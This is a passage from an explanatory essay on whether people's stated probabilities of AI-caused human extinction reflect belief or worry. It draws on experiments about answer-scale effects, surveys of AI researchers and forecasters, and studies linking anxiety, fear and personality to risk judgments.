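The institute's two forms were close to the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same thing. The researcher could also test whether a poor grasp of small numbers is the cause by asking everyone about causes of death with known rates, such as bee stings and bicycle accidents. If people who did well on those questions gave similar answers about extinction whichever group they were in, that would suggest the others were relying on the form because they didn't understand the numbers.

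### The same patients on two scales

An older experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the scale, because it changed the available answers without adding examples. Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, showed 191 people, mostly students, 32 invented descriptions of psychiatric patients. Participants estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether the patient was dangerous, and whether the authorities should force the patient into hospital if necessary.

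Half the participants chose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The other half had five extra options at the low end, from "less than 1 chance in 1,000" to 5%, and a single option for everything above 40%. The average probability was 44% on the ordinary scale and 12% on the scale with small numbers. Merging the high options could account for some of this drop, but not for the rise from 11% to 68% in the share of answers at 10% or below.

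People's verdicts on the patients changed much less. People using the ordinary scale called the patient dangerous in 37% of cases and wanted to use force in 49%, compared with 30.5% and 40% for those using the other scale. The two groups also agreed almost perfectly about which patients were more likely to be violent, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average probabilities.

Most participants had a fairly sharp threshold above which they called a patient dangerous. The median threshold was 60% on the ordinary scale but 20% on the scale with small numbers. Slovic and Monahan point out that both were about three fifths of the way up the list of options. Participants seem to have chosen a position on the scale, which then determined the number they gave.

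This casts doubt on the threshold of around 30% that Coleman and colleagues found when they asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. If they had offered a scale with many small probabilities, people might have named a much lower threshold while caring just as much about extinction.

### Do experts and superforecasters do it too?

Slovic and Monahan found the same pattern among clinicians who work with the courts, although experts might be expected to resist these effects because many settled on a view long before they saw a form. A larger study, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000), confirmed the pattern. In it, 409 members of an American association for psychiatry and law judged summaries of real patients. They gave lower probabilities when the scale offered more small values, even after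 instruction in how to make such judgements.

These clinicians knew a lot about violent patients, but that doesn't necessarily make them good with probabilities. Superforecasters are more practised, and the rounding tests that Mellers and colleagues describe show that their exact figures carry information, at least about ordinary political and economic events, which are unlike extinction. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which compares superforecasting with a rival approach that puts warnings about systemic risk first, concedes that it is unclear how much superforecasting methods can improve probability judgements of rare, high-impact events.

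In September 2024 Karger said the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the "1 in X" form on superforecasters or experts. None of the posts listed on the institute's forum page by November 2025 mentions such a test in its title. If the new form lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold, a far weaker effect than the graduates showed, their 1% would become 1 in 100,000.

### Finding a better way to ask

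Asking people about a very unlikely event may inflate the probability they give it. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post written with the institute, explains that people usually ignore such events but give them too much weight when asked about them. The post calls this a "Heisenberg effect", after the idea in physics that measuring something can disturb it. The institute planned to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. A reader, Stan Pinsent, suggested asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure.

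A larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov compares ways of asking about events of low and medium probability and scores the answers for accuracy. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the difference would last.

Prediction markets offer some evidence that people can overstate small probabilities even when they aren't worried. On Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events such as elections, a contract that costs five cents and pays a dollar if it wins must win 5% of the time to break even before fees. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, analysed more than 300,000 contracts and found that cheap ones win far less often than they need to break even. Some buyers may simply enjoy betting on a long shot, so the price isn't a pure measure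 of belief. But fear that a hopeless candidate will win is unlikely to be the reason buyers overpay.

The market results give some reason to think 5% is too high for extinction, although they involve very different events. They don't support an estimate of 1 in 15 million, because prices of a few cents can't show how people judge chances of one in a million.

### Fifty per cent as "I don't know"

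When surveys ask people to write in the probability of a fairly unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, surprisingly many write "50". Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded that some of these people mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. The surplus of 50s disappeared when respondents chose from a list of options instead of writing their own number.

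A few such answers can badly distort an average. Suppose 90 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 1%, and the other 10 write "50" because they have no idea. The average is 5.9%, a figure nobody in the group believes. The median is still 1%, which is one reason to prefer medians in these surveys.

If the ten people who wrote "50" have no idea how likely extinction is because they have never thought about it, their answer measures neither expectation nor worry. They would still look like the most alarmed people in the sample.

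A list of options removes the surplus, but as the psychiatric patients showed, it also influences the answers. At a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity if AI companies went largely unimpeded. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had written their own figures. Only one of the seven options was below 5%, and the range from 5% to 20% was labelled "unlikely", so anyone who thought a catastrophe unlikely and went by the label would have given at least 5%. The middle option, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who didn't know. The paper mentions both the options and the fact that the audience chose to attend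 as possible causes of the high median.

Another solution is to let people write any number and then ask what they meant by it. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, did this with 1,020 people who had estimated their chances of living or dying in the next ten years. Each person said whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. Surveys about extinction could easily add the same question.

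### Worry has no fixed price in percentages

The simplest version of the substitution account fails. It holds that people answer the extinction question by converting worry into a probability at a fixed rate, so that mild worry always comes out as 5%. If that were true, the graduates' worry would have had to fall to almost nothing between the two forms. Nobody appears to have measured their worry, but reading about coins, lightning and presidents is unlikely to have reduced it that much.

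The simplest version of the evidence account has an equally serious problem, because the graduates had learned nothing about extinction that could justify dividing their estimates by 750,000. Slovic and Monahan suspected that their participants had no consistent, quantitative probability in mind. If the same is true of extinction, many respondents have only a vague belief, such as "very unlikely", and the number they give comes from the form of the answer. The evidence, distortion and reaction accounts all assume that respondents have a credence definite enough to report, but these respondents would not have one.

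People could still be substituting worry for probability in a looser way. A slightly worried person might answer near the bottom of whatever scale the form offers, which would be 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on another. A calm person who vaguely believes that extinction is very unlikely would do the same, so we can't tell by changing the form whether the answer began as a feeling or a belief.

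Changing the form of the answer can even lower the number while increasing the worry. The clinicians in the 2000 study gave lower estimates when they answered in frequencies, such as how many out of 100 similar patients would harm someone, than when they gave a probability. Yet at any given level of likelihood, they judged the patient a higher risk if they had used frequencies. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. Clinicians may picture ten violent people when they think of "ten out of 100 patients" but no particular person when they think of "a 10% chance."

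Asking for numbers may also hide some of the influence of feeling. *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure* (2026) introduces a questionnaire that measures people's tendency to think bad events are more likely than good ones, which psychologists study in connection with mental illness. It offers only verbal answers because earlier studies found the tendency weaker when people answered in numbers. A survey that asks only for percentages could therefore show a weaker link between feeling and judged likelihood than the same survey with verbal answers.

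## Do the numbers change with the severity of the outcome and the length of time?

The answer format can change someone's estimate enormously without changing how it ranks against their other estimates. A person who can't tell whether the chance of human extinction is 5% or 1 in 15 million can still know that it is lower than the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and lower over 20 years than over 100. Estimates based on what people expect to happen should be lower for worse outcomes and shorter periods, while estimates that mainly express worry may hardly vary, or may vary in the wrong direction.

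Public statements rarely show whether a person's estimate changes with the severity of the outcome or the length of time, because most speakers give only one number. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no deadline in the statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people may disagree with each other, but a single figure from each is not enough to check whether that person's estimates are consistent.

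### What coherent answers look like

If one event can't happen without another also happening, the first can't be more probable than the second. Human extinction can't be more likely than "extinction or permanent disempowerment", because the second includes every case of the first. Likewise, extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100, and extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from all causes. Someone can consistently give both events the same probability only if they see no chance of the extra cases, such as extinction between 2050 and 2100.

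The rule gives the direction in which an estimate should change but not the amount. To calculate the amount, we have to assume how the risk is spread over time, and the simplest assumption is that it is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction over 100 years, (1 − *r*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9, so *r* is about 0.105%. The chance of surviving 20 years is then 0.9 to the power of 20/100, or about 0.979, which leaves about a 2.1% chance of extinction. A person who says "10%" for both periods seems to have ignored the length of time.

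But that person may not think the risk is constant. Suppose they expect a 1% risk each year during a decade in which companies build superintelligence. After that, they think humanity will either be dead or have the technology under control, in which case the yearly risk will fall to 0.005%.

| Period | Chance of extinction if the risk is constant | Chance of extinction if the danger falls early |
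|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 2.1% | 9.6% |
| 50 years | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| 100 years | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If this person rounds to the nearest whole number, they will answer "10%" all three times and be perfectly coherent.

Some forecasters seem to expect the danger early. The post *probability of ai caused disaster* combines forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, into a 13.2% chance of an extreme disaster caused by AI this century. When forecasters assumed such a disaster would happen, their median date for it was between 2035 and 2037. A constant yearly risk would put the median around 2060.

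So giving the same probability for a short and a long period is more suspicious for some dangers than for others. There is no reason to expect most of the century's large asteroids to arrive in the next decade, so someone who gives the same probability of an asteroid disaster over 20 years and over 100 probably hasn't thought about the length of time.

Anyone who says there is a 5% chance that AI will *ever* cause extinction must also expect the yearly risk to shrink or end. If it stayed at any fixed level above zero, extinction would eventually be almost certain.

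### Electric shocks, kisses and lung cancer

When the numbers don't vary, researchers suspect emotion, because strong feelings often respond weakly to probability, as they did in the volunteers waiting for electric shocks. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect, meaning that people react to how bad an outcome is with little regard for how likely it is.

In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found a similar pattern in how much people said they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock, which would be painful but harmless. *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks* (Heard and Rakow, 2022) reports that the median price of avoiding the penalty was $1 when its probability was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the median prices were $7 and $10. If $7 were a fair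 price for avoiding a 1% chance of a shock, avoiding a 99% chance should have been worth almost $700.

A large replication project, Many Labs 2, later tested the same theory on pleasant outcomes. If strong feelings make people neglect probability, more people should choose a kiss from a film star over cash when the chance of getting either is 1% than when both are certain. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a database of replications, records a small difference in the opposite direction, about 0.08 standard deviations. The entry lists no other replication of the 2001 paper. The failure weakens the general theory, but Many Labs 2 did not test the result about shocks.

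Heard and Rakow's own experiments support a milder version of the effect. They showed 85 psychology students graphs of how the risk of lung cancer rises with years of smoking and how the risk of a car crash rises with speed. The curves were identical except for their labels. Students marked on a line how risky a given level of smoking or speed was, how safe it was, and how important it was to stay below it.

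The students rated both dangers higher when the risk was higher, so they had not ignored the statistics. But their ratings rose less for lung cancer than for car crashes. Heard and Rakow found the same pattern in a second study, with 100 students and staff at another university. In that study, the pattern was clearest among people who read a single sentence about the risk, and it did not appear reliably among those who saw a graph. The study was too small to establish that the format caused this difference.

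Fear of cancer is one explanation, and the upper limit of the rating scale is another. In both studies, people already rated lung cancer well above car crashes at the lower level of risk, so the cancer ratings had less room to rise.

### From ignoring probability to ignoring severity

In all these experiments, researchers told people how likely an outcome was and then measured their reactions. In a survey about extinction, researchers instead describe an outcome and ask people how likely it is. So evidence that feelings ignore probability is not evidence that people ignore severity when they state probabilities.

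Numbers that stay the same across outcomes and deadlines are evidence of worry only if respondents base their numbers on a feeling, and that feeling is about as strong for one outcome or deadline as for another. The first assumption is the substitution account, which the test is supposed to examine. The second is doubtful, because feelings do respond to severity. In the study of 32 health problems by Ferrer and colleagues, people were more afraid of the more serious conditions but thought them slightly less likely. If stated probabilities followed fear, they should therefore be *higher* for extinction than for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, which would be incoherent but would still be a change with severity.

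However, people may feel much the same about extinction and a disaster that comes close to it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

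Only 23% of the British respondents and 19% of the American ones chose the second difference. The others evidently didn't think extinction was uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering, and overlook the future that humanity would lose. When the researchers reminded British respondents that survivors could recover and go on to a long future, the share who chose the second difference rose to 50%, and to 77% when they described that future as a utopia.

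These answers are about how bad the outcomes are, so they can't show whether people would also give them similar probabilities. But they would help interpret a survey that found people gave the same probability to extinction and to the death of 80% of humanity. The probabilities might reflect a feeling that barely distinguishes between the two. But people who overlook the future that extinction would prevent may also overlook how much harder it would be to kill the last survivors than the first billion, so they could give both outcomes the same probability without being afraid.

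### Ten per cent for one danger, five for all of them

The most quoted evidence of incoherence comes from surveys of AI researchers run by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. Each respondent saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

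| Question | People asked | Median | Mean | Share who answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity without anyone losing control of AI, for example if someone used an obedient AI to design a plague. The second question is therefore narrower than the first, but its median is twice as high. In 2022, when about 150 people answered each question, the medians were also 5% for the first and 10% for the second.

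Much of this gap comes from rounding. Respondents tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median is the middle person's answer, so a small difference between groups can move it from one round number to the next. In 2023 just under half of the first group answered 10% or more, so its median was 5%. In the second group that share was about four percentage points higher, just over half, so its median was 10%.

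Rounding doesn't explain the whole difference. The means differ by 3.2 points, and with groups of this size, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The narrower question seems to have raised people's answers a little.

Worry could be the reason, since lack of control is part of dread, or the wording may have given respondents a mechanism to imagine. Some people may also have misread the question, which asked for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or disempowerment. If they assumed the inability and estimated only the chance that disaster would follow, they could coherently give a higher number.

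AI Impacts added a 100-year limit in 2023. The median was 5% with or without it, but the share who answered 10% or more fell from 47% to 41%, and the mean fell by almost two points, so some respondents evidently noticed the limit. We should also expect a small drop if respondents think the danger will come this century. The same survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

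Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts treats the similar answers as a strength. Grace argues that if one group gives at least 5% for the next 100 years and another gives at least 5% for all time, researchers as a whole must think the overall risk is at least 5%. The logic is sound if the answers are credences, but a sceptic could take the similarity as a sign that respondents were giving a stock answer whatever the details.

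The surveys can't show whether researchers' answers vary with severity, because no version has a question about extinction alone. AI Impacts acknowledges that some respondents may have been thinking mainly of disempowerment or other disasters, in which case "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

A fourth question in the survey produced a larger inconsistency. Almost everyone divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that can outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the means for extinction or disempowerment in the table were between 14% and 19%, depending on the wording. We would expect the mean for "extremely bad" to be at least as high, because the category seems at least as broad and respondents were told to assume that someone would build such machines.

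Worry probably didn't change enough to explain much of this difference, because the same people answered both questions in a survey that took about 15 minutes. The questions about extinction came at the end, so earlier questions about dangers may have had some effect. A simpler explanation is that people who divide 100% among five outcomes must leave room for the good ones, so someone who writes "20%" when asked only about extinction may have less than that left for it.

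Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. Researchers' attitudes may have changed considerably since 2023, when 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a different survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

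### When the same people answer for several dates

Members of the public give higher probabilities for longer periods when asked about several. In a July 2018 online survey, 395 Americans estimated the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, with the questions in random order. The median answers were 1%, 5% and 20%. The share who answered zero fell from 34% for 50 years to 7% for 500 years.

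These medians are close to what a constant yearly risk would produce. A 5% chance over 100 years would imply 2.5% over 50 years and 23% over 500. The median for the next 50 years differs most from this pattern. It is so low that the first two medians imply about four times as much risk in the second 50 years as in the first.

Worry alone can't easily explain a twentyfold rise. A disaster in the year 2400 would kill nobody now alive, so few people are likely to be much more worried about the next 500 years than about the next 50. But anyone who has just written "1%" for 50 years can see that the answer for 500 should be higher. They could choose the first number from a vague feeling and adjust the others by common sense, and the answers would be coherent even though they all depended on that feeling.

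A fairer test would compare only people's first answers, when they had no earlier number to adjust. If people asked about 500 years first gave about the same answer as those asked about 50 years first, the rise in the full results would come mostly from people making their own answers consistent.

Specialists' forecasts also vary with the deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If the yearly risk were constant, 10% by 2100 would imply about 0.6% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050, so these experts expect the risk to be somewhat higher in the earlier years. Assuming slow progress, their medians for the same three dates were 0.08%,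 1% and 2%.

Their answers varied even more with severity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that in the institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Grace and colleagues report a median of 3% among the tournament's AI specialists for extinction caused by AI. Superforecasters' estimates fell by a similar proportion, from 2% for catastrophe to 0.38% for extinction. If these forecasters had only been reporting their worry, they should not have given the worst outcome the lowest number.

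People may find it harder to keep their answers consistent across several dangers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, such as cyberattacks and inequality. The experts judged that 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks surely overlap, and $100 billion is a small loss for a catastrophe, so the experts may not have contradicted themselves. But a person who answers "more than 10%" for one risk after another may never consider what the answers imply together.

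### Rounding, different people and haste

Numbers can stay the same for several reasons unrelated to feeling. With small probabilities, rounding can hide a large difference. Someone who believes there is a 0.6% chance of extinction by 2050 and a 1.4% chance by 2100 will write "1%" both times, although the second probability is more than twice the first. Rounding is a weaker explanation for answers of 5%. AI Impacts points out that a person whose real estimate was 0.0001% would naturally round it to 0% or 1%.

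Comparisons between surveys are even less reliable, because different people answered each one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public's median was 35% for the event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Americans in the Rethink Priorities survey gave 15% for extinction caused by AI, and comparing the two figures suggests that the public hardly distinguishes between 50 deaths and eight billion. The public seems to distinguish fairly well if we instead use the 2% that college graduates gave on the percentage form. Even groups asked identical questions can give very different answers. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two groups of more than 200 Americans about extinction within 50 years, using the same wording and list of options. The median was 1% in one group and less than a thousandth of 1% in the other.

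Grace used random assignment, which makes groups comparable on average but doesn't help respondents notice the wording that differs between versions. A researcher who saw only the 100-year version had nothing to compare it with and may have skimmed past the last few words.

The AI researchers were also inconsistent about matters less frightening than extinction. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. People are unlikely to find one wording much more frightening than the other, so fear probably explains little of this gap of almost 70 years. If small changes of wording can move emotionally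 neutral forecasts this far, the difference between 5% and 10% for extinction is poor evidence of worry.

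## Do anxious people give higher probabilities?

If worry inflates estimates of catastrophe, people who worry a lot should tend to give higher numbers than people who rarely worry. Psychologists distinguish trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, from state anxiety, which is how anxious a person feels at a given moment. Comparing people by trait anxiety is a weaker test than frightening some of them at random, because anxious people differ from calm ones in other ways too. But it is closer to a survey about extinction, where respondents also differ in temperament.

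### Anxious patients and Oxford students

In 1983 Gillian Butler and Andrew Mathews asked anxious patients, depressed patients and healthy people to rate how likely good and bad events were to happen to themselves and to someone else. Both groups of patients rated the bad events as more likely than the healthy group did. They also rated these events as more likely to happen to themselves than to someone else, while the healthy group made no such distinction. The groups did not differ reliably on good events. Depressed patients responded much as anxious ones did, so anxiety may not be the only cause of the higher ratings.

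Butler and Mathews (1987), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Risk Perception*, then studied 57 Oxford undergraduates, 31 of whom were four weeks away from a major exam. The students rated the likelihood of 48 events on a nine-point scale, once at the start and again the day before the exam. Some events concerned the exam, such as examiners marking unusually severely, and others were everyday mishaps, such as damaging a friend's tape recorder. Half the events were described as happening to the student and half to someone else.

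By the second session, the average state anxiety of students with an exam had risen from 37 to 49 on a standard questionnaire, while the other students' had barely changed. Students with an exam also raised their ratings of how likely bad events were, relative to the other students, even for events unrelated to exams. Twenty of them answered a third time a week after the exam, before they knew their results, and their ratings had fallen again. They had presumably learned nothing new about the unrelated events in the meantime, so this fits the distortion account, in which feeling shifts belief. But the effect was small, and the rise in ratings among students with an exam was not statistically significant on its own. On the day before the exam, these students also rated failures in it as more likely than other misfortunes, so their anxiety did not affect every estimate equally.

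At both sessions, students with higher trait anxiety tended to think bad events were more likely to happen to them and good events less likely, whether or not they had an exam. Trait anxiety made little difference to what they expected for Sam. Butler and Mathews suggest that anxious people have more extensive memories of threats to themselves, which come to mind easily when they judge a risk, and fewer memories of threats to other people.

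Human extinction would happen to the respondent as well as everyone else, but a question about extinction by 2100 doesn't mention the respondent, and many adults expect to be dead by then. If anxiety mainly raises estimates of personal misfortune, it may influence answers about 2100 less than answers about the next ten years.

Later research broadly supports the connection in adults. *Attentional Control and Estimation of the Probability of Positive and Negative Events* cites several studies in which people with more trait anxiety tended to think bad events more likely. The evidence on children is less consistent. According to *Anxiety and judgements about emotional events in children and adolescents*, earlier studies found that anxious children gave bad events no higher probabilities than other children did, and thought them more likely to happen to someone else.

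Butler and Mathews' students chose points on a scale, so their answers don't show how many percentage points anxiety might add. The difference may be smaller in percentages, since other researchers have found that the tendency to expect bad events is weaker when people answer in numbers.

### Fear and anger as lasting traits

Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* found that fearful people are pessimistic and angry people optimistic. The finding came partly from a study of lasting traits, in which 601 students filled in personality questionnaires and estimated their chances of experiencing various events compared with other people's. The angry students' estimates were closer to those of happy students than to those of fearful ones.

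Lerner and Keltner attribute the difference to the sense of certainty and control that goes with anger but not with fear. A person used to feeling in control might expect to avoid a heart attack by exercising, while someone who feels helpless might expect to have one anyway. If they are right, fearful and angry people should differ most about ambiguous events, where it is unclear how much control anyone has. They found this pattern in another study, but it compared only people who scored unusually high on one emotion and not on the others.

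*Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* (Lu, Efendic and Feldman, 2025) repeated three of the original studies in a single online survey of 780 Americans. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. Participants answered questions about their usual levels of fear, anger and happiness, and the fear score included a standard measure of trait anxiety. They then rated how likely 23 events were to happen to them compared with other online workers of the same age and gender, from −4 (very much less likely) to +4 (very much more likely). The bad events included cancer, car theft and being sued, and the good ones included a new job offer and a trip to Europe.

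The table shows how each emotion was related to optimism. A negative number means that people who felt more of the emotion were less optimistic. The adjusted figures compare people who were alike in the other two emotions, and give the difference in optimism, in points on the rating scale, for each extra point on the emotion questionnaire.

| Events | Fear: correlation | Fear: adjusted | Anger: correlation | Anger: adjusted |
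|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.39 | −0.21 | −0.15 | +0.22 |
| Good | −0.18 | −0.19 | +0.06 | +0.68 |
| Bad | −0.36 | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Ambiguous | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.05 | +0.51 |
| Unambiguous | −0.36 | −0.14 | −0.19 | +0.10 (not significant) |

The adjusted figures support Lerner and Keltner's account for all events combined, and for good and ambiguous events separately. The account fails for bad events, the category that includes human extinction. Fearful people were pessimistic about bad events, as predicted, but so were angry people. This result fits the older and simpler view that any unpleasant feeling goes with pessimistic estimates.

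The replication therefore casts doubt on the suggestion, drawn from the September 11 experiment, that someone furious with AI companies might give a lower probability of catastrophe. The two results don't contradict each other, because being angry about one event is different from being an angry person. But the replication gives no reason to expect people prone to anger to give low probabilities of catastrophe.

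Even for the events as a whole, angry people were slightly more pessimistic than others before the adjustment for fear and happiness. Anger and fear had a correlation of 0.54, so people who are often angry also tend to be often afraid. Anger was associated with optimism only after the adjustment.

Lu and colleagues also measured hope, which is pleasant but, like fear, involves uncertainty and little control. Hopeful people were more optimistic about ambiguous events than fearful people, but the two groups should have judged these events similarly if certainty and control determined their judgments.

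Fear was related to participants' estimates but not to their choices. In one survey problem, people chose between a programme that would save a fixed number of lives in a pandemic and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. The correlation between fear and willingness to gamble was only −0.03. Alempaki and colleagues similarly found that frightening people did not change how much they bet at known odds.

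The ratings of life events are limited evidence about extinction because participants compared themselves with other people. A fearful person who gave cancer a high rating may have felt unusually unlucky without believing that cancer is common. This comparison doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill everyone.

### Personality and opinions of AI

Research on AI has mostly compared people's personalities with their opinions of the technology. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, has the title closest to this question. In June 2023 they surveyed 402 US residents, some of whom had just talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. Hedrih reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (2026) that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

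Lonely people and people high in neuroticism (a personality trait that involves frequent anxiety, low mood and other unpleasant emotions) tended to view AI's effects on the world less favourably. Agreeable people, people with better social lives and people more familiar with technology tended to view them more favourably.

Guingrich and Graziano's study measured attitudes, not probabilities, despite its title. Its abstract uses "p(doom)" as a name for extreme negative attitudes towards AI. Someone could disagree with "I worry that AI will take over the world" because they think a takeover is unlikely, or because they expect one but don't worry about it. People high in neuroticism worry about many things, so they may be more likely to agree with any statement that begins "I worry", whatever they believe about AI.

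In other studies, the relationship between neuroticism and attitudes to AI has been weak or has gone the other way. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, predicted before collecting their data that neurotic people would view AI more negatively. Among 298 American adults, neuroticism correlated at −0.07 with positive attitudes, which was not statistically significant. Belief in conspiracies was a better predictor, at −0.22. In *GAAIS-J*, which tested a Japanese questionnaire, neuroticism correlated at 0.14 with negative attitudes to generative AI, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

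*The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* found that, among 253 medical students in China, more neurotic students tended to have fewer negative attitudes toward AI (a correlation of −0.26). Medical students may think of AI mainly as a tool for their future work, so their attitudes may have little to do with whether it could kill everyone.

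Neuroticism is also broader than anxiety. In *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues (2025) found that people who scored higher on a questionnaire about sensitivity to anxiety tended to have more negative attitudes to AI. Their participants were 704 Hungarians, mostly young women at universities. A person could agree with one of the negative statements on the attitude scale, that artificial intelligence is "sinister", without expecting a catastrophe.

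A study of fear of AI itself found a much stronger relationship. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Fear of the singularity had a correlation of 0.51 with expecting bad consequences from it, such as more loneliness. But someone can fear superhuman AI without being an anxious person. Participants also rated what the singularity would do if it happened, so someone could strongly agree that it would make people lonelier while giving it a 1% chance of happening.

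A sense of control may matter for AI as well. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, another study of attitudes, with 543 participants, links the feeling of being in control of one's own life with a tendency to be overly optimistic about AI's benefits and neglect its dangers.

No published study appears to have compared trait anxiety with a numerical estimate of AI risk. If the relationship were as strong as the correlation of 0.36 between fear and pessimism about bad events in the replication, differences in anxiety would account for about 13% of the variation in people's answers. That would be enough to matter in a survey average, but most of the disagreement between people who say "1%" and people who say "50%" would have other causes. The weak results for neuroticism suggest the true figure may be smaller.

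### If anxious people did give higher numbers

Even if a survey found that anxious people give higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe, that would not show that anxiety had led them to exaggerate.

Anxious people might give higher probabilities because they have noticed more evidence of danger. They tend to pay more attention to threats, so an anxious engineer may read an incident report that a calmer colleague skips, and learn something that justifies a higher estimate. The same engineer may also mistake an ambiguous test result for a sign of danger. A survey would record the same correlation between anxiety and higher estimates whether it came from better information or from mistakes like this.

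The belief could also have come first and caused the anxiety, as in the reaction account, since it is alarming to conclude that everyone may soon die. People report how they generally feel on trait anxiety questionnaires, so someone who has dreaded AI for two years might score as an anxious person despite having been calm before. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, attributes fears about humanity's future partly to a habit of interpreting uncertain events as catastrophes, but also to media stories and warnings from prominent experts. A person who becomes anxious after hearing Geoffrey Hinton give a 10% chance of extinction may have raised their estimate because they trust his judgement. Researchers could rule out this order of events by using anxiety scores from before people had heard of the danger, although early anxiety might still have led some of them to read more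 about it.

Anxious people may give higher probabilities for personal risks because they are in more danger. A student who panics in exams is more likely to misread a question, and so may be right to give a higher chance of failing than a calmer student does. This explanation doesn't work for human extinction, because the danger is the same for everyone. If one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and another at 30%, at least one estimate is wrong, though each may be reasonable given what that person knows.

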